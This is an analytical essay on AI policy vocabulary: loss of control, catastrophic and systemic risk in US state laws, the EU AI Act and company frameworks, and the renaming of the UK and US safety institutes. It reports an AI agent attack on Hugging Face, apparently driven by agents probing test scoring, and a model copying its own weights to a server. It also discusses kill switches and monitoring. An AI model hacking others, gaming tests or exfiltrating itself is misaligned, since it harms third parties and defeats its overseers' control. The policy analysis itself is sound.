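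It is hard to say how much the mild wording helped to bring the governments together, because the declaration also offered something to almost everyone and required little of them. It mentions health, education, bias, privacy and clean energy before it turns to the most capable models, and it later includes a promise to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. The governments agreed to identify shared risks, develop their own policies and support a research network.

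Using "alignment" instead would have been imprecise. CSER's *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* warned that "key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined" and asked governments and companies to give academic and civil society groups the resources to develop the methods.

### A definition that changed in a year

The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which gave governments a fuller definition of loss of control. The January 2025 edition described systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible".

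The older wording leaves open whether a disaster counts if people can recover from it at enormous expense. The newer wording includes such disasters, which suits emergency planners because they can do something about them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses the older wording, "no clear path".

Bengio and colleagues treat misalignment as the most common concern among several possible causes of loss of control. A system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. In February 2026 they saw early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a dangerous level. Agents often lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves. In one laboratory study, however, a model copied what it had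 been told were its own code and weights to a new server.

Some of this assessment was soon out of date. According to METR's investigation, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They could evidently keep working towards a goal for longer than the February assessment suggests. But the attack is weaker evidence about whether an AI could survive an attempt to shut it down, which the definition also requires.

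Experts disagree about loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues did not claim otherwise. Some think it could end in human extinction, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The name lets governments plan for the risk without deciding which view is right, as they plan for floods that may not happen.

### Warning signs, circuit breakers and kill switches

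Security analysts applied methods from intelligence work to loss of control. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) proposed a system of "indications and warning", the kind of checklist intelligence officers use to spot an attack before it begins. Kelly had served in the FBI. The system's seven indicators include deception, attempts at self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) looks at whether analysts could detect such incidents from public information.

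Emergency planners ask what to do once prevention has failed. The RAND Corporation, which does much of its research for the American government, published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adapts the steps that cybersecurity teams follow after a break-in: detect the problem, verify it, contain it, remove the threat and recover.

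Gruetzemacher distinguishes failures in which an AI resists people from failures in which nothing resists them. In the second kind, for example, trading systems from several companies could react to each other so fast that they drain money from the markets before anyone can step in. An automatic circuit breaker, like those stock exchanges already use to halt trading, would interrupt this. An AI trying to stay in control could adapt to a circuit breaker, so governments would need measures they can escalate, from closer monitoring to cutting off networks and finally electricity. He also cites a RAND analysis of global options, including shutting down the internet and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics.

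Measures this drastic could kill people, so Gruetzemacher wants governments to secure food, medicine and power supplies beforehand. He argues that this preparation is politically easier than a pause in AI development and can start before alignment is solved. He is probably right about the politics, because a company can support better emergency plans without slowing down, and a government can pay for them without deciding whether anyone should build the dangerous system.

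American politicians have proposed giving the work to different departments. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the largest models to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Some of the tests would be classified. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which also has sponsors from both parties, would put an under secretary for AI security at the Department of Commerce in charge of oversight. It would require independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

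The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would amend the law on homeland security. Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

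Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, argued that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, a news report on Lieu's website. This shows why "control" appeals to people who want AI to advance, since they can present the restriction as a way to earn public trust. But the phrase may not have been essential. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the government could act after a loss-of-control event, or after unintended conduct by an AI that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The second condition would give Homeland Security a role even if the bill did not mention loss of control.

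### Slow surrender and obedient machines

People could also give up control gradually by handing more and more decisions to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. Bengio and colleagues call this "passive" loss of control and set it aside in a footnote. Stix and colleagues leave it out because it is so uncertain, but the Singapore Consensus includes "passively ceding control" in its definition.

Gruetzemacher includes the slow version too, as a form of accidental loss of control, but his remedy, a circuit breaker, fits it badly. A circuit breaker works when people can switch a system off, repair the fault and switch it on again. If a country has relied on AI for so long that nobody remembers how to run the power grid, switching the AI off would itself cause a disaster. Dealing with the slow version requires decisions about work, education and political power long before an emergency, which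 are outside an emergency planner's job.

The definition also excludes systems that remain under control but are used for harmful purposes. An AI that helps a dictator watch every citizen, and does exactly what he orders, is not operating "outside of anyone's control", even if the citizens have lost control of their lives. Governments usually treat such cases as misuse, if they address them at all, and a government is unlikely to describe its own surveillance as misuse.

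Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, try to close both gaps. They argue that writing on loss of control rarely defines control, and they define it as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. On this view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI disrupts the food supply enough that they cannot get what they need. Control is also relative to the group in question, so a dictator can have it while the citizens have lost it.

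This definition better describes what people care about, but it is less useful to a ministry. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time and does not require very capable AI, so an official who adopted their definition would still need to know which of the many losses it covers are emergencies.

### Attempts to measure it

An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called loss of control "poorly defined to date". The term technically covers both a chatbot getting around one of its own restrictions and the end of humanity.

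Congress has not made the term clearer. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as a loss-of-control scenario. One is that a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which could apply to a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200. Another is that it pursues goals its designers did not intend. Researchers call this misalignment and treat it as a cause of the outcome officials call loss of control, but the bill counts it as loss of control itself. The FRONTIER Act makes "loss of control" of a model a critical safety incident, but its list of definitions does not include the phrase.

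Stix and colleagues worry that a loose definition will lead people to raise alarms over minor faults until officials stop listening. They propose three grades. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

To place scenarios on this scale they used two measures: severity, or how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence, or how hard it is to stop. Only 12 of their 40 scenarios were concrete enough to price. They converted the cost of each into a score out of 100, with extinction at $550 trillion:

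score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is a cost of about $1.4 billion, a figure taken from a US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. This boundary scores 62 and extinction scores 100, although on these figures extinction costs about 390,000 times as much. A reader who glances at the scores could therefore badly misjudge the difference.

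A more serious weakness is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both measures. They give reasons to expect longer disasters to cost more, but using one estimate means that the graph contains no separate information about persistence. An irreversible event with a low cost would look mild. The lowest estimate for any scenario is also $30 billion, so none of them falls in the lowest grade, where most real incidents would presumably belong. Stix and colleagues say that their boundaries are not exact and invite others to improve the method.

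Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use numbered levels based on whether people can still intervene. At level 3, the situation is serious but people can still correct it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* with the authors, that ability may start to break down at level 4, and the system may be hiding what it does. The institute describes level 5 as one where corrective measures no longer work. These levels would be more useful than a cost estimate during an incident, when nobody knows the total cost, but two analysts could easily disagree about whether a system has reached level 3 or 4.

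The Hugging Face break-in shows how much depends on the definition:

| Definition | What it requires | Was the break-in a loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Probably not |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Probably, because OpenAI failed to direct its agents |
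| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any of seven behaviours, such as acting beyond the intended scope | Yes |
| Stix and colleagues' grades | Damage, measured by cost | A "deviation", unless it cost more than about $1.4 billion |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' levels | How far people can still intervene | Level 3 or 4 |

### What to call the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI described the break-in as an "unprecedented" cyber incident (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). A cyber incident usually calls for better containment, and OpenAI did tighten its controls. But Axios reported in August that the company also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, which suggests that the problem did not lie only in its defences. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

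After examining the agents' behaviour and reasoning, METR concluded in its August 2026 report that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. This is closer to what researchers mean by an alignment failure. It directs attention to how OpenAI trained and tested the agents, because an agent with the same aim might look for another way out after engineers fixed the first.

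Journalists preferred "rogue". The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* said the models had hacked another company "without human direction". *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), another report on Lieu's website, said the models "went out of control". "Rogue" makes the danger easy to picture, but it suggests that a machine has turned against its makers, which is more than METR found. It also draws attention away from the company that trained the agents and ran the test.

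Lieu used the same word when he said the government needed clear authority to "shut down rogue AI models". By August he also spoke of "unauthorized hacks of other companies" (Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). His demand stayed the same, but his description of the problem shifted from a machine out of control to something more like a crime. Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI, opened in September, focused on the company's conduct.

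The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it would probably ask whether companies had misled their customers about safety. That question does not fit the break-in well, because the victim was another company. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating the AI industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. But Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the incident cannot have prompted it.

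The draft of the Kill Switch Act also predates news of the attack. It is dated 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Lieu had other reasons for concern, including the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models. The incident gave the sponsors a powerful example for a bill they had already written, but lawmakers had still reached no consensus on a federal framework for AI that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

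The dates suggest that each party's description mostly followed from what it already did or wanted. METR studies models, Lieu wanted a power to shut them down, and the commission polices business practices. OpenAI is a partial exception, because it used the language of security but also changed its training plans.

The word "rogue" also made a kill switch seem a more obvious remedy than it was. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, so nobody at the company knew during the attack that there was anything to switch off. Better monitoring would have helped more, and the bill's lesser-known requirement that companies report incidents to the government might have too.

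## Existential, catastrophic, severe and systemic in laws and declarations

The proposed Kill Switch Act sets its threshold at 10 deaths. Other laws and agreements set a much higher threshold or give no number, and they describe the harm as critical, catastrophic, severe or systemic. How a law defines these words determines which dangers a company has to study, even though they mean much the same in conversation.

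The most copied American definition comes from California. State senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Wiener's second, SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act to match it, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The table compares these laws with the EU's AI Act, the promises AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and two companies' own policies.

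| Text | Term | Size of the harm | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Critical harm | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and crimes, at least $500 million in damage | A weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a crime by a model acting with little oversight, or something comparably grave |
| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended, SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | A single incident in which the model does one of three listed things |
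| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No number | Specific to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations |
| Seoul commitments | Severe risk | No number | Each company sets its own thresholds |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Applies to the kinds of ability that OpenAI tracks |
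| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Catastrophic risk | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | The model causes the harm directly, and it would not have happened otherwise |

### Three conditions at once

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than the term suggests. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists three conditions that must all be met. The harm must exceed one of the two thresholds in the table, and it must come from a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

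The law also excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere. If a model repeats instructions for a poison from an ordinary website, and someone uses them to kill 200 people, the deaths don't count under its definition of catastrophic risk. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), this exclusion follows the advice of a working group that Newsom set up after his veto. The group wanted lawmakers to concentrate on the danger AI adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines.

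SB 1047 originally had a broader version of this exclusion, which covered any harm that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. The same committee's earlier analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), noted that this might exempt a robot that stabbed people, because its maker could have stabbed them himself. The committee limited the exclusion to information.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the Illinois version virtually identical. All three states apply the definition to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings estimates about five to eight companies are large enough to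 fall under California's SB 53.

### A cyberattack and a chatbot

Suppose an AI model breaks into a power company's systems and does $800 million of damage, but nobody dies. SB 1047 would have required the model's developer to study the risk of such an attack beforehand, because the target is critical infrastructure and the damage exceeds $500 million. SB 53 would not, because the damage falls short of its $1 billion threshold. Lost equity, such as a fall in the power company's share price, does not count toward that threshold.

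SB 53 covers cyberattacks only if they are conducted without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that cost $2 billion could fall outside the law if a criminal directed the model throughout. SB 1047 also covered a model that gave someone precise instructions for an attack.

If 60 people killed themselves over two years after long conversations with the same chatbot, the deaths would pass the threshold of 50 but would not be a single incident, and the chatbot would probably have done none of the three listed things. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes an earlier draft of SB 53 that referred to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which might have allowed the deaths to be treated as connected. But that draft required more than 100 victims. The legislature later halved the number and dropped "scheme, or course of conduct".

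| Text | Attack costing $800 million | 60 separate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes, if it hits critical infrastructure | Arguable. The bill put no number on mass casualties, but the chatbot's conduct would probably have to amount to a crime |
| The three state laws | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Probably | Possibly, as harm to public health |
| Seoul commitments | Depends on the company's thresholds | Depends on the company's thresholds |
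| OpenAI and Anthropic policies | No | No |

It is uncertain whether European law would treat a chatbot encouraging a desperate person to die as a systemic risk, because such a risk has to be specific to the most capable models. A company could argue that a much weaker chatbot can do the same harm.

The state laws require companies to report some incidents far smaller than a catastrophe. If a developer loses control of a model and even one person is injured as a result, the developer must tell the state within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The 50-person threshold therefore mainly determines what companies plan for.

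### Why the laws do not say "existential"

People worried about extinction helped write and promote these bills. One sponsor of SB 1047 was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the 2023 extinction statement. The Assembly committee opened its 2024 analysis with a letter in which employees of AI companies warned of "human extinction". It called the amended bill a strong framework for addressing that danger. The bill itself, however, defined harm by casualties and damage in dollars.

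The sponsors' public case was similarly restrained. The Action Fund's letter to the committee mentioned the safety of Californians and national security, while Wiener's statement began with medicine, climate science and other benefits of AI. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said the bill targeted weapons of mass destruction and attacks or crimes that cause $500 million in damage. None of these statements explains why "existential" is absent, but Newsom's veto message suggests why the word would have been a liability. He wanted regulation based on "empirical evidence and science" and praised federal work on "demonstrable risks". A developer can at least estimate whether an attack on a power grid would cost $1 billion, but has no past cases from which to estimate the chance of human extinction.

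A definition based on extinction would also be hard to enforce. Courts could not wait for the harm to happen, and experts who disagree about whether AI could ever kill everyone would disagree about every case. In its 2025 analysis, the Assembly committee described loss of control as one of the "more speculative" risks.

Groups concerned with extinction lost little by accepting the threshold of more than 50 people in California's SB 53, since most dangers that could kill everyone could also kill that many. The Existential Risk Observatory and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative both supported the bill. But the threshold gives companies no reason to prioritize a danger to all of humanity over a danger to a single town. The law's definition of "catastrophic" risk would also miss the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because this existential risk involves no single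 incident.

Companies have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included existential risk in its definition of catastrophic risk. The 2025 version defines "severe harm" only in terms of deaths, injuries and economic damage.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The committee's lists of supporters and opponents show how much the politics changed. In June 2024, 39 organisations supported SB 1047. Most were AI safety groups, small technology firms and investors, but they also included a large trade union. Nineteen organisations opposed the bill outright, including associations of fuel retailers and traffic-barrier companies, whose members were unlikely to train the kind of model it covered.

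By September 2025, more than 50 organisations supported SB 53 and five opposed it outright. Another four, including the California Chamber of Commerce, said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. The Chamber had opposed SB 1047 outright. Anthropic was now a supporter, as were the University of California, the state's labour federation and several groups that campaign for children and parents.

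The lists show positions at one point in time, and the first predates the final text of SB 1047. It includes no large AI company as a supporter or opponent, but in August 2024 OpenAI opposed the bill, and Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Some organisations may not have had time to update their positions after late changes to SB 53.

Wiener's new term, "catastrophic risk", sounds more alarming than "critical harm", so milder language is unlikely to be the reason that opposition fell. The duties had become much lighter:

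| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a summary of the risk assessment |
| Emergency shutdown | Developers must be able to carry one out | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Compulsory | Not required |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million |

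SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power, so its maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million.

Anthropic cited the duties as a reason for supporting SB 53. In its letter to the Assembly committee, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." The Chamber and two other trade associations objected to fines, reporting rules and the focus on large companies. They used the phrase "catastrophic risk" themselves when arguing that a small developer could also build a dangerous model. Their only complaint about the term was that employees reporting a danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk" might interpret it in different ways.

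Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 does little to explain why he signed SB 53. He said that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and might miss dangerous smaller ones, but SB 53 also focuses on the largest models. The label "light-touch" does not explain the different outcomes either. Wiener called SB 1047 "reasonable, light-touch" in August 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and the committee used the same adjective for SB 53 a year later.

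Some of the wording in SB 1047 created opponents. The term "full shutdown" alarmed programmers who publish their models for anyone to download, because they thought they might have to build in a switch that worked on other people's copies. The committee narrowed the definition to models that a developer controls. An early draft also exempted developers who could show, before training, that a model would have no "hazardous capability". The Chamber called this a catch-22, since a company cannot test a model before it exists. Both terms defined developers' duties, so the committee could calm the critics only by changing what developers had to do. Brookings attributed part of the wider dispute to misrepresentations of the bill's text.

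It also helped SB 53 that the governor's own experts had recommended more transparency and that the largest companies were already publishing safety frameworks. The definition was probably not why the children's groups joined, since it excludes most of the harm they campaign about.

New York is harder to interpret because the definition and the duties changed together. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Its maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the original text required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. California's "foreseeable and material risk" is easier to meet, so New York's definition became wider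 in this respect while the penalties shrank.

Illinois kept the definition but restored mandatory annual third-party audits, starting in 2028. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the three laws as a national standard driven by the states. The definition probably spread because companies and legislators wanted matching rules. The industry had complained of a patchwork of state laws when it asked Congress to bar them, and matching rules weaken that complaint.

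### "Severe" and the companies' own thresholds

In Seoul, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised to publish the thresholds at which "severe risks" from their models would be intolerable without further safeguards. They did not agree on how many deaths or how much damage would count as severe, which made the commitment easy to sign but left each company to define the term for itself.

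*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one, using 65 criteria based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores involve judgment and cover only the documents, so a company may do more or less in practice than it has written down.

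California's SB 53 now relies on companies' own safety frameworks. The law defines catastrophic risk, but each company decides which capabilities would make a model pose such a risk and how it will respond. The state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. This may encourage companies to write vaguely, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

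The thresholds in the state laws matter because they are much lower than those the companies chose. OpenAI's 2025 threshold is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That damage figure is over a hundred times the one in California's SB 53, so a company that planned only for harm on OpenAI's scale would miss many risks the law requires it to assess.

### Europe's short list

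The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they can spread widely. This definition leaves a company with a very long list of possible harms to examine. The European Commission can apply the systemic-risk rules to a model below the computing threshold, for instance because many businesses use it.

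A code of practice, which independent experts drafted with advice from companies, academics and campaign groups, shortened the list. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. The first draft, from November 2024, named six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and AI that automates AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, companies had to assess only four in every case, and these remained in the final version that July:

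- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The voluntary code had moved discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights to a list of risks that companies could consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that the code was narrowing a law they had already agreed. They had a good argument, because the Act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk. The argument for making these risks optional is that systemic risks must be specific to the most capable models, whereas even a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate, and other parts of the Act deal with such programs. But if thousands of employers rely on the same advanced model, a bias in it can affect far more people than a bias in any single company's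 software.

The final code is a partial compromise. Companies must treat the four listed risks as systemic. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have some discretion over which of these qualify. The critics have reason to worry about this difference, because Stelling and colleagues found that companies concentrate on predefined dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and that most score near zero on commitments to look for unknown ones.

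The term "systemic risk" causes a separate problem because it has other meanings elsewhere. In finance, it usually means that one failing bank could bring down others. Bengio and colleagues apply it to the effects of widespread AI use, such as job losses. Under their scheme, all four risks on the European list count as malicious use or malfunctions rather than systemic risks.

The Assembly committee used both meanings of "systemic risk" in its analysis of SB 53. It listed job losses, market concentration and environmental damage as systemic risks, following the 2025 edition of Bengio's report. A few pages later it quoted the working group's description of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for models "posing systemic risk", without mentioning that the meaning had changed. A legislator who read both passages could easily conclude that the EU regulates large models mainly to protect jobs.

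## From safety to security: the institutes renamed in 2025

A minister can rename a research institute without the legislative vote needed to change the wording of a law. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. Less than four months later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both bodies rely on the cooperation of the companies whose models they test.

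The British body had gone through what the chair of a parliamentary committee called "continual name changes", according to a UK Parliament transcript, before it became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) points out that the institute could keep its acronym, AISI, when "safety" became "security" in 2025. The change would have been hard to express in Chinese, which has one word for both ideas.

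### "The work won't change"

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* attributed the new name to the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would not "focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless said the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

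Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He said the new name brought the institute "into line with public expectations" and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. He also warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle (2025) said the name reflected priorities that the staff had "always focussed on".

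That is not quite true. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) notes that the previous prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had also asked the institute to study harm to society. The institute had invited grant applications on whether AI could manipulate public opinion, or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services. The table compares the institute's subjects before and after the announcement.

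| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, with closer ties to defence and intelligence bodies |
| Crime | No dedicated team | A team shared with the Home Office |
| AI that escapes human control | Yes | Yes, through research on alignment, control and autonomy |
| AI's influence on people's opinions | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | No |

The "after" column relies mostly on the AI Security Institute's own list of research areas, which shows what it works on but not how many people work on each subject. The list includes research on whether AI systems can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. In October 2025 a minister also told Parliament that the institute studied "risks from autonomous systems" (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

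Reporters had expected a narrower programme. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer seemed concerned with AI running amok, and Fortune (2025) reported a week later that it had explicitly given up work on disinformation. The announcement ruled out work on freedom of speech but did not mention disinformation. The new name and the list of crimes probably made the change look bigger than it was.

### Budget and staff

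The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* (2025) gives the institute £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million a year for four years "to maintain current operations", a cut of 9 percent before inflation. The figures start in the financial year after the renaming, so they cannot show whether the budget rose or fell when the name changed.

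In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, half the amount the department had planned for all four years. The Treasury listed the money under the heading "AI Security", next to funding for biosecurity and cyber defence.

The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the funding increase to recent break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. These events explain the timing much better than the institute's name, which was already 20 months old. But the name may have helped the institute fit into a package about national defences.

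The institute's technical staff has grown to more than 100, and by March 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chief scientist and its research director came from the AI laboratories and the University of Oxford. The same report describes their subject as "AI safety and security research", so the word "safety" remains in official use.

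### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, five months after Kyle dropped "safety" from its name, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund that started with more than £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Other supporters included Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, and the Canadian and Australian AI Safety Institutes, which still had "safety" in their names.

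More than 800 applicants from 42 countries responded, and 60 projects won grants averaging about £450,000 each. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a separate £5 million fund for "AI security" research, which paid at most £200,000 per project. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Clark (2024) told Parliament that the institute had offered the same maximum in 2024 under the name "Systemic Safety Grants".

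Many of the alignment projects have little to do with crime or hostile states. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli want to make training more predictable, since developers today can produce a good model without knowing beforehand which of many possible solutions training will settle on. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

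Officials described the same fund differently to different audiences. At the launch, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned that misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control", DIGIT reported. The institute also tells applicants on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that people may be unable to understand or control future systems. But when the UK government announced the larger sum in February 2026, it presented the money as a way to encourage "trust and public confidence in AI" while the technology changed public services.

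The division is not strict. A minister told Parliament that the institute was "looking closely at the question of alignment", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, and the smaller fund used the language of security with researchers. Still, the Alignment Project is good evidence that a name chosen for ministers need not determine what research an institute funds.

The fund's future is less certain than the institute's. In February 2026 the institute said that applications for a second round would open that summer. Its website now says the fund is closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

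### America drops "safety" without choosing "security"

The word "safety" had fallen out of favor in Washington well before Lutnick changed the institute's name. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". A week later Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that recent hires at NIST, the standards agency that housed the American institute, expected to lose their jobs in government-wide cuts.

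In early March, NIST sent new terms to scientists who worked with the institute. According to Biometric Update, NIST told them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The publication links the instruction to the administration's campaign against "ideological bias" in AI.

Such an instruction affects some research more than others. A scientist who tests whether a medical program fails on unusual patients can call the work reliability research and continue. Rip and Voß found similar relabelling among sustainability researchers, who added a word instead of avoiding one. A scientist who tests whether the program works worse for black patients would find relabelling harder, because fairness is the subject of the study.

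The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the new name on 3 June. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also promised that AI systems would remain "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) found this somewhat contradictory.

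The renaming makes more sense if Lutnick objected to rules on what AI may say, not to testing. Fortune noted that he had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) suggests that some people had come to think "AI safety" included emotional harm, a highly partisan subject in the United States. If so, the term's breadth, which had helped win over academics after 2015, had become a disadvantage.

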